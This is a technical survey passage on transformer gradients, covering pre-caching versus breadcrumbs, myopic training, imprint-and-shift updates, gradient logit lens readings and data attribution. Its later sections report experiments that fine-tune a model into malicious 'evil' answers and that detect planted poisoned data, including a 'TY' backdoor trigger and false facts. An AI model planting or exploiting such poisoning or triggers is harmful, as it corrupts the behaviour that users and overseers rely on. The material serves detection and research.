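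The cosine between two gradients compares their directions and ignores their lengths. In the residual stream, gradients at neighbouring layers often have a high cosine simply because of the residual connection. For gradients from two different texts, randomly paired texts are a better baseline than random vectors. Random 4,096-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, but real gradients may share a common component.

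To test a hypothesis, a researcher can project the gradient onto a known direction, such as the difference between the unembedding rows for "Paris" and "Rome", scaled to length one. If the target is the loss, a positive projection means that moving along this direction raises it. Projections onto random unit vectors show how large a value to expect by chance.

Averaging gradients before taking the norm can give a different result from averaging their norms. If two texts have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average norm is 1, but the norm of the average is 0. The average norm measures how sensitive the loss is to the activations on individual texts, while the norm of the average also depends on whether the gradients point in similar directions.

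## Which predictions train an activation

The vector h(ℓ,i) at token i affects the prediction made at that token and, through attention, every later prediction. If L_j is the loss of the prediction at token j and L is their sum, the activation gradient splits into two parts:

∂L/∂h(ℓ,i) = ∂L_i/∂h(ℓ,i) + Σ_{j>i} ∂L_j/∂h(ℓ,i)

The part before the plus sign comes from the token's own loss, and the rest comes from losses at later positions. After the last layer, only the first part remains, because no attention follows.

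The total gradient can hide how an activation separately affects its own loss and later losses. Suppose h(ℓ,i) has two coordinates, its own loss has gradient (0.3, 0), and the later losses together have gradient (−0.3, −0.4). The sum is (0, −0.4). The first coordinate appears not to matter, although raising it would hurt the next prediction and help later ones. The second coordinate has no effect on the next prediction, but training still pushes it up because that helps later predictions.

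### Separating the terms

The most direct method is to run one backward pass from each L_j, which gives every term separately but takes 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token text. Two passes are enough to separate the gradient from a position's own loss from the gradient from later losses. The first is an ordinary backward pass. In the second, each position computes the keys and values it reads from earlier positions using detached copies of those positions' residual vectors, which pass no gradient back. Every vector then receives gradient only from its own position's loss, and subtracting this from the ordinary gradient leaves the part from later losses. The split is exact because in a causal transformer no path leaves a position and returns to it.

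*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) uses an approximation that takes less compute to choose which tokens to train on during fine-tuning. It scores each token by its own loss gradient plus an estimate of its effect on later losses. The estimate includes effects through attention values but omits those through attention scores.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, apply the same split to the weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so they imagine a separate copy θ_i at each one and write the weight gradient as

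Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂L_j/∂θ_i

These terms form a triangular table. The diagonal terms (i = j) train each position to make its own prediction, while the off-diagonal terms (i < j) train it to help with later predictions.

Earlier studies showed that a token's hidden state often contains information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the off-diagonal terms train the model to compute something at token i that does not help the prediction there but will help later. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, those terms are not needed, because the features that are best for the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

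Myopic training removes those terms. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but their losses no longer train the earlier hidden states. The myopia gap is the increase in loss compared with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic gradient descent leads to weights that are optimal for each current prediction, given what earlier positions compute. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which transformers don't have, so the evidence for transformers comes mostly from the experiments.

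### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help. At each position n the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the switch is 0, the correct output is x_n. If it is 1, the correct output is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

The prediction at position n does not depend on sin(10x_n), but later predictions do. A two-layer transformer can compute this value at position n in the first layer and let later positions add up the results in the second. Otherwise, a later position has to compute ten sines at once.

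The table shows the error of ordinary and myopic models, divided by p because only a fraction p of positions need the sum. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Linear probes, which are linear models fitted to predict a quantity from an activation, recovered sin(10x_n) from the activation at position n after the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes could not have computed it from x_n, because the two have almost zero correlation. Ordinary training therefore produced pre-caching even when nine in ten of the stored values were never used.

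### Myopic language models

On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading past states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 under myopic training. The myopic model thus gets 94% of the benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. This result favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

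The myopia gap could be small despite a lot of pre-caching if the harm to current predictions nearly cancelled the benefit to later ones. To check for this, the table includes a third model that can devote all its computation to the current prediction, because the ordinary model supplies the past states. It improves on the ordinary model by only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens does little harm to GPT-2's current predictions.

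However, the sequences were only 64 tokens long, and the gap may be larger in normal use, because the myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text but fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

The gap also depends on the task. When Wu and colleagues trained the same design to multiply numbers, the ordinary model got 99% of four-digit by eight-digit problems right, while the myopic model got 26%. Padding five-digit numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which could use the additional positions for computation, but it lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar dependence on the task without using gradients. Hidden states carried information mainly about the next few tokens in models trained on formal grammars, but about much later tokens in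 models trained on long path-finding problems.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each on 10 million sequences. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

This trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. The Pythia models had already received ordinary pretraining, so myopic fine-tuning had to replace whatever pre-caching they had learned. Larger models also trained with smaller batches, so the largest received eight times as many updates as the smallest. A reviewer of *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a blog summary of the work, asked whether equal training time puts myopic models at a disadvantage. One author replied that this would strengthen the finding of little pre-caching in GPT-2,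 since it would make the gap too large. But if the disadvantage grew with model size, it would weaken the conclusion drawn from the Pythia trend.

### Giving the two roles separate vectors

If one vector has to serve both the current prediction and later ones, giving each role its own vector might help. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting an extra "predict" token after every text token. The model predicts the next token at the "predict" token. Later positions can attend to text tokens at any distance, but to "predict" tokens only within a 64-token window.

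This design lowered the validation loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. But the extra tokens also give the model more computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control with the same extra tokens. In the control, the predict tokens rather than the text tokens stayed readable at any distance, so the same vectors again served both roles. At the largest size, the loss was 2.458 for the standard model, 2.410 for the control and 2.390 for the separated model.

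Most of the improvement at that size therefore occurs without separation. The advantage over the control is also nearly constant, between 0.019 and 0.021 at every size, so the growth from 0.042 to 0.068 comes from the extra computation. This is consistent with the Pythia trend, because a model can pre-cache more without increasing interference between the two roles. The main results come from single runs, but three runs at one size confirmed the advantage over the control.

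For the weights used at one position, Monea and colleagues also measured the length of the gradient from the loss k tokens ahead, divided by the length of the gradient from the current loss. This ratio was higher at text tokens in the separated model than in a standard model, and lower at predict tokens. The design makes such a difference likely, because the current loss reaches a text token only through attention from the predict token. The separated model's lower loss is better evidence that separation helps.

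*LightMTP* (2026) found a related trade-off in models trained with an additional loss for predicting several tokens ahead. Making future tokens easier to read from the last hidden layer eventually made next-token predictions worse.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Myopic training measures pre-caching for a whole model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies how individual features arise, especially those that don't help predict the next token. A feature here is a direction w in the residual stream, and its value on a text is w·h(ℓ,i).

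For a chosen layer ℓ and position i, the weight gradient can be divided into three parts according to the path it takes. The direct part comes from the loss at i and passes through h(ℓ,i). The pre-cached part also passes through h(ℓ,i), but comes from losses at later positions. The shared part doesn't pass through h(ℓ,i), but it can still change the feature there because all positions use the same weights. For example, if a feature helps predictions at position 40, the weights that compute it there may also compute it at position 10.

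To calculate the parts, Rofin and colleagues repeat the backward pass with h(ℓ,i) treated as a constant, which blocks every path through it. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights and "sg" for the blocked version:

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The three parts add up to the full gradient ∇L (their Proposition 3.1). This is because losses before position i don't depend on h(ℓ,i), so blocking it doesn't change their gradients, and for all other losses, the blocked terms cancel.

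The direct and pre-cached parts come from backpropagating the two parts of the activation gradient at h(ℓ,i) to the weights. The shared part does not appear in that gradient, so the gradient at a vector can't fully explain how the vector's features arose. The shared part also covers many causes. For example, a feature may count as shared at position 10 because it was pre-cached at position 40.

### How much each signal builds a feature

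To measure a signal's effect on a feature, Rofin and colleagues compare the feature's value during training with its value in the final model. With θ for the current weights and θ* for the final ones, they define the mismatch as

R = ½(w·h_θ − w·h_θ*)²

A signal's influence is the rate at which its share of the weight update reduces R. Suppose the value is 1 now and 3 in the final model, so R = 2. If the direct signal raises the value by 0.1, the pre-cached signal raises it by 0.2 and the shared signal lowers it by 0.05, then to first order they change R by −0.2, −0.4 and +0.1. Summing each signal's contributions over all training steps gives its total influence.

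The method needs two training runs because w and θ* aren't known until the first ends. Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit linear probes to find w, then repeat the run with the same starting weights and data order while recording the influences. They also correct for Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each weight's update according to past gradients. They track a separate running average for each of the three signals and apply the same rescaling to all of them, so that they still add up to the actual update.

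One experiment used sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten tokens that depend on them. In one task, the second half repeats tokens that most often came after "A" in the first half. A two-layer model can solve this by marking, at each position, whether the previous token was "A". The mark can't help predict the random tokens, but the model needs it to predict the second half. Ordinary models reached 99% accuracy on the first token of the second half, while myopic models reached 76%.

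Blocking the shared signal requires separate weights for the two halves. In this task and a simpler one, probes detected the relevant feature least reliably when Rofin and colleagues blocked both the pre-cached and shared signals, and more reliably when they restored either one.

### Unneeded squares in Othello

OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Researchers can read the board from its activations, but earlier work had found this representation fragile, especially for boards with the same legal next moves. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version and classed each occupied square as useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves, and as not useful otherwise.

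Probes read useful squares better than the others at every layer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each signal's total influence.

| Signal | Useful squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal clearly helped the model represent useful squares but had no clear effect on the others, which the model learned from the shared signal and, to a lesser extent, the pre-cached one. This explains why the model represents squares it doesn't currently need, and why it represents them less well. The results come from one training run, so the intervals don't show how much the influences vary between runs.

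### Syntax and position in small stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. Yet probes could predict parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both, and the direct signal influenced these features more than the pre-cached one did. The exception was a token's position within the full story, which the pre-cached signal influenced more in the middle layers. The model had to infer this position because it saw only 64-token excerpts.

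The loss gap of 0.76 is over six times the gap in GPT-2, although these models are far smaller. A difference in how the two studies do myopic training may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the input to the key and value matrices, so those matrices still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it at the output, so the matrices learn only from each token's attention to itself. The larger gap could therefore partly reflect poorer attention rather than the loss of pre-caching.

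### A final model does not contain its history

Repeating the training run takes too much compute for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute method on Gemma 2 2B. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to write an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. They removed one feature at one token and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The score Q is the total change in later predictions divided by the change in the immediate next-token prediction.

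Features with very high or very low scores were more often about code, mathematics or text structure. The highest score, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code, and the lowest, 0.002, belonged to a feature for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages. Adding high-Q features to the residual stream made the model generate more code and punctuation.

To first order, Q estimates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the final weights. The derivation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that the change is small, but removing an active feature may be a large change. Q can also be very high only because the immediate effect was close to zero. Q leaves out the shared signal, which had the largest influence on the unneeded squares in Othello.

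Even an exact ratio at the end of training would not show how the feature arose. A model might first learn a feature because it helps predict the next token, and only later develop attention heads that use it at later positions. Removing the feature from the final model would then mostly affect later predictions, even though the model learned it from the direct signal. In the story models, the pre-cached signal began to affect the position feature only partway through training. Activation gradients recorded from a finished model have the same limit, because they show only which losses are sensitive to a vector in that model.

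### Predicting later tokens is not the same as preparing for them

Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-cached features explain why future tokens can be read from hidden states. They trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features with high Q tended to align less with these maps than features with low Q. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but it is strong only for information that a linear map can turn into a specific token. A feature marking that the text is inside a class definition, for example, could help predict many later tokens without identifying any one of them.

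A future token can also be readable from a hidden state without the model having planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, but the task requires no planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced activations to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

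## From activation gradients to weight updates

Training computes the update to a layer's weights from the layer's input and the activation gradient at its output. The updated weights then produce different activations.

### One outer product per token

Take a linear layer y = Wx, and let g be the loss gradient at its output. The weight in row i, column j multiplies the input x_j and adds the result to the output y_i. A small increase in that weight changes y_i at the rate x_j, and so changes the loss at the rate g_i x_j. Together these products form the matrix g xᵀ, the outer product of g and x. Every token passes through the same weights, so the contributions add up:

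∂L/∂W = Σ_t g_t x_tᵀ

Every row of g xᵀ is a multiple of x, so the matrix has rank one, and the weight gradient for a text of n tokens has rank at most n.

Katz and colleagues proved this bound and tested how often real gradients reach it. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false answers. They ran one backward pass per prompt through GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B, with the false answer as the target. Outside the last layer, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer the rank was one, because the loss came only from the last token's prediction and no attention follows that layer's MLP.

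The bound makes the gradient much easier to inspect. The prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" is six tokens long in GPT-2 medium, so the gradient of one MLP matrix, which has about 4.2 million entries, can be written as six pairs of vectors.

### Imprint and shift

In the earlier one-neuron example, the input was x = (0, 0.5) and the neuron's output was 1. The gradient at the block's output was g = (−1.000, 0.576), and the gradient at the neuron's pre-activation a was 0.288. The outer-product formula gives a gradient of 1·g for the neuron's output weights and 0.288·x for its input weights.

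Gradient descent subtracts both gradients, scaled by the learning rate η. The output weights move by η·(1.000, −0.576), where (1.000, −0.576) is the target's vector minus the average token vector. The input weights move by −0.288·η·x, so the neuron responds slightly less to this input. With η = 0.1, the output weights change from (0, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.442) and the input weights from (1, 2) to (1, 1.986). Rerunning the block on the same x gives h = (0.099, 0.939) instead of (0, 1), and the loss falls by 0.132.

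Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift". The update to the input matrix imprints the layer's own input: it adds a multiple of x to each neuron's input weights, or subtracts one, so the neuron fires more or less strongly when a similar input returns. The update to the output matrix shifts what the layer writes. If φ is the vector of all neuron outputs, updating only the output matrix and rerunning the same input changes the MLP's output by

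−η‖φ‖² g

Neurons with negative outputs contribute to the same shift, because their weights change in the opposite direction and the two signs cancel.

On a different input with neuron outputs φ′, the change is −η(φ·φ′)g. In the example, the input x′ = (1, 0) is at right angles to x, but, like x, it makes the neuron output 1. The shift therefore affects x′ as much as it affects x, while the imprint has no effect on x′. The gradient g shows which way an update moves the layer's output, but how much the update affects other texts depends on which neurons they activate.

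### Reading a gradient as a list of tokens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final norm and unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Katz and colleagues applied it to the gradients at MLP outputs. Without the norm, token k's score is w_k·g, where w_k is the token's unembedding vector and g is the gradient. This score is the rate at which the loss changes as one adds w_k to the activation, so adding the lowest-ranked token's vector would lower the loss fastest.

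This is why the target appears among the *least* probable tokens. Its vector enters the gradient with the negative weight p_y − 1, and gradient descent reverses the sign. In the three-token model, the scores of a, b and c are −1.000, 0.576 and 1.000, so the target, a, ranks last. The top of the list is harder to interpret. Token c ranks first, even though the model gave b a higher probability, because c's vector points directly away from a's.

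For the prompt "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", "Paris" was the lowest-ranked token in most layers of GPT-2 small. Some of the other readings were related words, such as "Macron". The next table shows layer 14 of GPT-2 medium for the Messi prompt, again with the target "Paris". The vocabulary contains more than one version of "Paris".

| Token | Length of gradient | Lowest-ranked tokens |
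|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

Across the 100 prompts, the gradient at the last token ranked the target near the bottom in most layers of GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 xl and Llama2-7B. The model's original answer tended to rank fairly high in the later layers. When Katz and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the prompt "Eddy Cue is employed by" and the target "BBC", the highest-ranked token at the last position was often "Apple".

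The gradient of the input matrix, by contrast, consists of copies of the layer's inputs. At "plays", the highest-ranked tokens for the input were "football", "golf" and "alongside", which reflect what the model had computed so far and are unrelated to the new target.

Katz and colleagues also mapped the lengths of these gradients in GPT-2 xl. Most were close to zero. The large ones were at the subject's tokens in early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers, although in an appendix they place both groups in slightly later layers. A token's contribution to the weight gradient has length ‖g_t‖·‖x_t‖, so a map of ‖g_t‖ alone shows only roughly where the weights change most.

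### What the direct path guarantees

At the last token, the residual connections carry the output gradient down to every layer, so each layer's gradient contains the target's vector unless the blocks' corrections cancel it. Finding "Paris" in one of these gradients confirms the formula for the output gradient but is weak evidence about what that layer represents. Finding related words is weak evidence too, because any token whose vector resembles that of "Paris" will also get a low score.

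The loss in these experiments came only from the last prediction, so the gradient could reach earlier tokens only through attention. Reading "Paris" from the gradient at the token "plays" means that adding the "Paris" vector there would lower the loss, presumably because later attention heads would copy it to the last position. Across the 100 prompts, the target also generally ranked low in the gradients at earlier tokens, which suggests that GPT-2 xl often has such a copying route.

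The gradient at "Messi" has the same norm as the one at "for", but its lowest-ranked tokens are meaningless fragments. The loss therefore depends on something about the subject that the logit lens can't turn into meaningful tokens. A useful control would be to subtract the output gradient from the last token's gradient at each layer and read only the remainder. Katz and colleagues did not do this, so their results don't show how much of each reading comes from the layers in between.

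Readings from early layers are also less clear. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence that the logit lens is unreliable there even for ordinary activations, is biased toward certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The score w_k·g is still an exact derivative in an early layer, but adding a token's output vector there may not affect that token specifically. Methods based on averaged Jacobians are designed to correct for this.

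Very short gradients are also a problem. A tiny vector gets almost the same reading as a vector of zeros, because of the small constant inside the norm and the fixed bias that GPT-2's norm adds. In GPT-2 medium, the reading for zeros has "the" and "and" near the top and "VIDIA" at the bottom. Katz and colleagues suggest scaling each gradient to length one before reading it. With the prompt "Pikachu is a type of" and the target "music", this replaced many unreadable entries with "music".

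### An edit without a backward pass

If the gradient at the last token is mostly the target's vector, one could use that vector in its place. Katz and colleagues tested this with an edit they call forward pass shifting. They run the model once on a prompt, record the neuron outputs φ at the last token in one MLP layer, and update the output matrix:

W_out ← W_out + η·w_y φᵀ

Here w_y is the target's row of the unembedding matrix. The table compares this edit with fine-tuning and three dedicated editing methods on 1,000 CounterFact examples in GPT-2 xl. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and paraphrase is how often it does so for rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is accuracy on similar prompts that the edit should not affect. All values are percentages.

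| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 |
| Fine-tuning layer 0 | 96.37 | 7.46 | 10.12 |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.59 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.73 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 10.98 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 |

The efficacy score is less impressive than it looks. Layer 35 is in the upper part of a 48-layer model, and the residual stream carries what the layer adds through to the model's output. Adding enough of the target's vector will usually produce the target, whether or not that layer stores facts. Katz and colleagues also chose the layer and learning rate that gave the best results on this benchmark.

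Fine-tuning the same layer is a more informative comparison because all three scores are close, so at layer 35 the target's vector can replace the real gradient with little effect on performance. Both edits roughly halve specificity. Katz and colleagues suggest that this happens because similar prompts share activation patterns with the edited one, as expected from the factor φ·φ′.

ROME does much better on paraphrases and barely affects similar prompts. It edits an earlier layer at the subject's last token, closer to where gradients are large but hard to read as words. The readable part of the gradient therefore seems to show how to change the model's answer, but it is a poor guide to where the model stores the fact. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not distinguish editing knowledge from shifting outputs.

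### Batches, Adam and norms

All of this concerns one prompt, one target and plain gradient descent. A training batch of 8,000 tokens produces 8,000 outer products per matrix. The rank bound of 8,000 is then uninformative for a matrix with 4,096 rows, whose rank can't exceed 4,096 anyway, and each neuron's update mixes the gradients of thousands of predictions.

Adam's rescaling changes the update further but leaves the activation gradients the same. On the first step, Adam divides each entry of the weight gradient by its absolute value, so only the signs remain. In the one-neuron example, Adam would move the output weights by η·(1, −1) instead of η·(1.000, −0.576). It would also move the second input weight by η instead of 0.144η, so the imprint would be much larger relative to the shift.

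The target would probably still be readable after such a step, because the cosine between a long vector with roughly normally distributed entries and the vector of its signs is about 0.8. On later steps, the update also depends on gradients from earlier batches, which may have had quite different targets.

The derivation of imprint and shift also leaves out normalization layers, so the gradient entering the residual stream is not exactly the average token vector minus the target token's vector.

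### Do activations move against their gradients?

A weight update at one token also changes the activations at all the others. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, derive the change in a residual-stream vector after one step of gradient descent:

Δh_t ≈ −η Σ_s J_t J_sᵀ g_s

Here J_t is the Jacobian of h(ℓ,t) with respect to all the weights up to layer ℓ. The activation would move exactly against its own gradient if J_t J_tᵀ were a multiple of the identity and the other tokens contributed nothing, but neither condition holds in a transformer. When Grant and colleagues took single steps on 100 texts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the change in activation and the negative gradient had a positive cosine on average but were not equivalent.

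They then altered activation gradients during fine-tuning to see whether this changed what the model learned. They trained the model on malicious answers to ordinary questions. The trait direction was the difference between the model's average activations on "evil" and "not evil" responses. At every layer and token, they either removed the gradient's component along this direction or forced it to weaken or strengthen the trait. Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

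| Training data | Direction | Normal gradient | Forced to weaken | Forced to strengthen | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Trait | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary | Trait | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Activation gradients along the trait direction can thus control what the weights learn, and a random direction has no such effect. But removing this gradient component had little effect, so the model did not need it to acquire the trait. This may be because J_t J_sᵀ, in the formula for Δh_t, can turn other gradient components into movement along the trait direction.

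Forcing the sign is also a much stronger intervention than removing the component. Normally the component is positive at some tokens and negative at others, and much of it cancels. Forcing one sign everywhere prevents this cancellation. The model forced to strengthen the trait on evil data scored 31.0 for coherence, compared with 89.4 after normal fine-tuning. When Grant and colleagues forced the weakening sign for three epochs instead of one, the activations moved far along the trait direction and coherence fell to zero.

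Projecting a dataset's activation gradients onto a trait direction before training sometimes fails to predict what a model will learn from the data. With hallucination data on Qwen3-4B, the average negative gradient pointed *away* from the hallucination direction, with a cosine of −0.14, but fine-tuning still raised the hallucination score to 99.2. Grant and colleagues had more success with a defence that adds the trait vector to the activations during fine-tuning. They correctly predicted from the gradients that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would offer little protection against evil. They describe the measurement as a useful check with known exceptions.

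### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Weight gradients can also link a model's behaviour to its training data. To first order, a small step on a training text lowers the loss on a test text by η times the dot product of their weight gradients. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up such products over several checkpoints from training. For a single linear layer, the outer-product formula turns the dot product into

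Σ_s Σ_t (g_s·g′_t)(x_s·x′_t)

where the primes mark the test text. Two texts count as related if some of their tokens have both similar inputs and similar activation gradients. It is therefore possible to compress the two factors separately instead of storing the full matrix. *Traceprop* (2026) records such compressed gradients during training itself, which saves a further pass over the data.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a method that doesn't use weight gradients. RepT represents each example by joining two vectors from the same layer, the hidden state at the last prompt token and the loss gradient at the first response token. It then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and the test case's.

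The test used fine-tuning data with bad examples planted in it. The first set mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. In the second, 5% of the 5,000 examples began with the trigger "TY" and had a response with altered sentiment. In each of the other two sets, 100 of the 1,000 examples contained a false fact, such as sodium's symbol, Na, given as the symbol for silver. The table shows what share of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted, for Llama2-7B.

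| Planted examples | Chance | RepT | Best of six weight-gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.425 |
| Trigger "TY" | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.085 |
| Silver as Na | 0.10 | 0.939 | 0.391 |
| Canada as Korea | 0.10 | 0.920 | 0.338 |

RepT was also faster than LESS, a method that compares weight gradients by cosine similarity. For a fully fine-tuned Llama2-7B, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. Li and colleagues found that using the hidden state and the gradient together worked better than using either alone.

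These tests show that RepT finds planted examples, but unlike the rest, those examples share a trigger word, a subject or a type of request with the test case. A simple text-similarity search might therefore find many of them too. Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with such a search. They also did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, which would show whether those examples caused the behaviour.

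The same caution applies to single tokens. Li and colleagues studied a model that gave Na as the element with atomic number 47. They compared gradients token by token, found that the token "Na" in the training data stood out, and called it the direct cause. But wherever the target is "Na", the direct path puts the "Na" vector into the gradient, so the gradients for two such tokens would match even if one token had no influence on the other.

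RepT's formula also doesn't put the hidden state and the gradient on a common scale. If the hidden state has length 100 and the gradient has length 1, the gradient can contribute only about 0.0001 to the cosine, and multiplying the loss by a constant changes how much it can contribute. Scaling each vector to length one would avoid the problem.

### Format, task and gradient size

Similarity between gradients may reflect the form of the answers more than their content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared the weight gradients of eight models. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after correction for noise, compared with near zero for the same benchmark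 in different types of format.

Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding matrices to keep shared answer tokens from causing the similarity. This only partly works, because the activation gradients in every layer still contain the answer token's output vector. But formats with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4, also aligned, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The effect also appears in data selection. LESS picks training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. For the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it chose examples with letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. Such examples may well improve the benchmark score, as Kim and colleagues note, but this doesn't mean they teach the skill the benchmark tests.

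Gradient size can be misleading as well. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps that taught it. Ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, found them at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

### Splitting training gradients into parts

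*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) looks for patterns across a whole dataset without choosing a behaviour in advance. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction examples and computed one weight gradient per example. After rescaling the gradients to correct for differences in curvature, Rosser wrote each one as a sum of a few directions from a shared set of 500, called atoms. An atom's coherence is the average cosine between the original gradients of the examples that use it most.

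Only 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and five exceeded 0.5. Those five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms grouped examples by type of task rather than topic. Rosser takes this as evidence of shared computational strategies, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest a simpler reading. The atoms may reflect answer format, since each of these tasks has a typical one.

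Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's weights, or subtracted them, at several strengths. The atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94% in one direction and lowered it to 0% in the other. This is good evidence that the atom captures something the weights control. Cases where an atom only suppressed a behaviour are weaker evidence, because any large enough change to the weights might do the same. The model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom. An atom's coherence score was a poor guide to its effect. The bullet atom scored only 0.103, while the yes/no atom scored 0.647 but raised its behaviour by just 12 percentage points.

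*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) starts from a chosen contrast instead. Its method compresses a weight gradient into a single number and learns to turn that number back into a weight update, here for switching between German definite articles. Using the gradient for the correct article made the method unstable, because models often predict that article so confidently that the gradient is almost zero. The study therefore uses the gradient for a wrong article, which is larger and more informative.

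## Estimating which activations matter

To find out which activations a model relies on for a particular answer, researchers usually replace an activation and measure how the output changes. Gradients can estimate the results of these experiments in advance, which saves a great deal of computation. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing an activation is a large one, so some of the estimates are badly wrong.

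### Activation patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. A standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the answer to "John". A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation h with its value h_other from the other prompt, and finishes the computation. The researcher then measures the change in a scalar target, here the difference between the logits of the two names.

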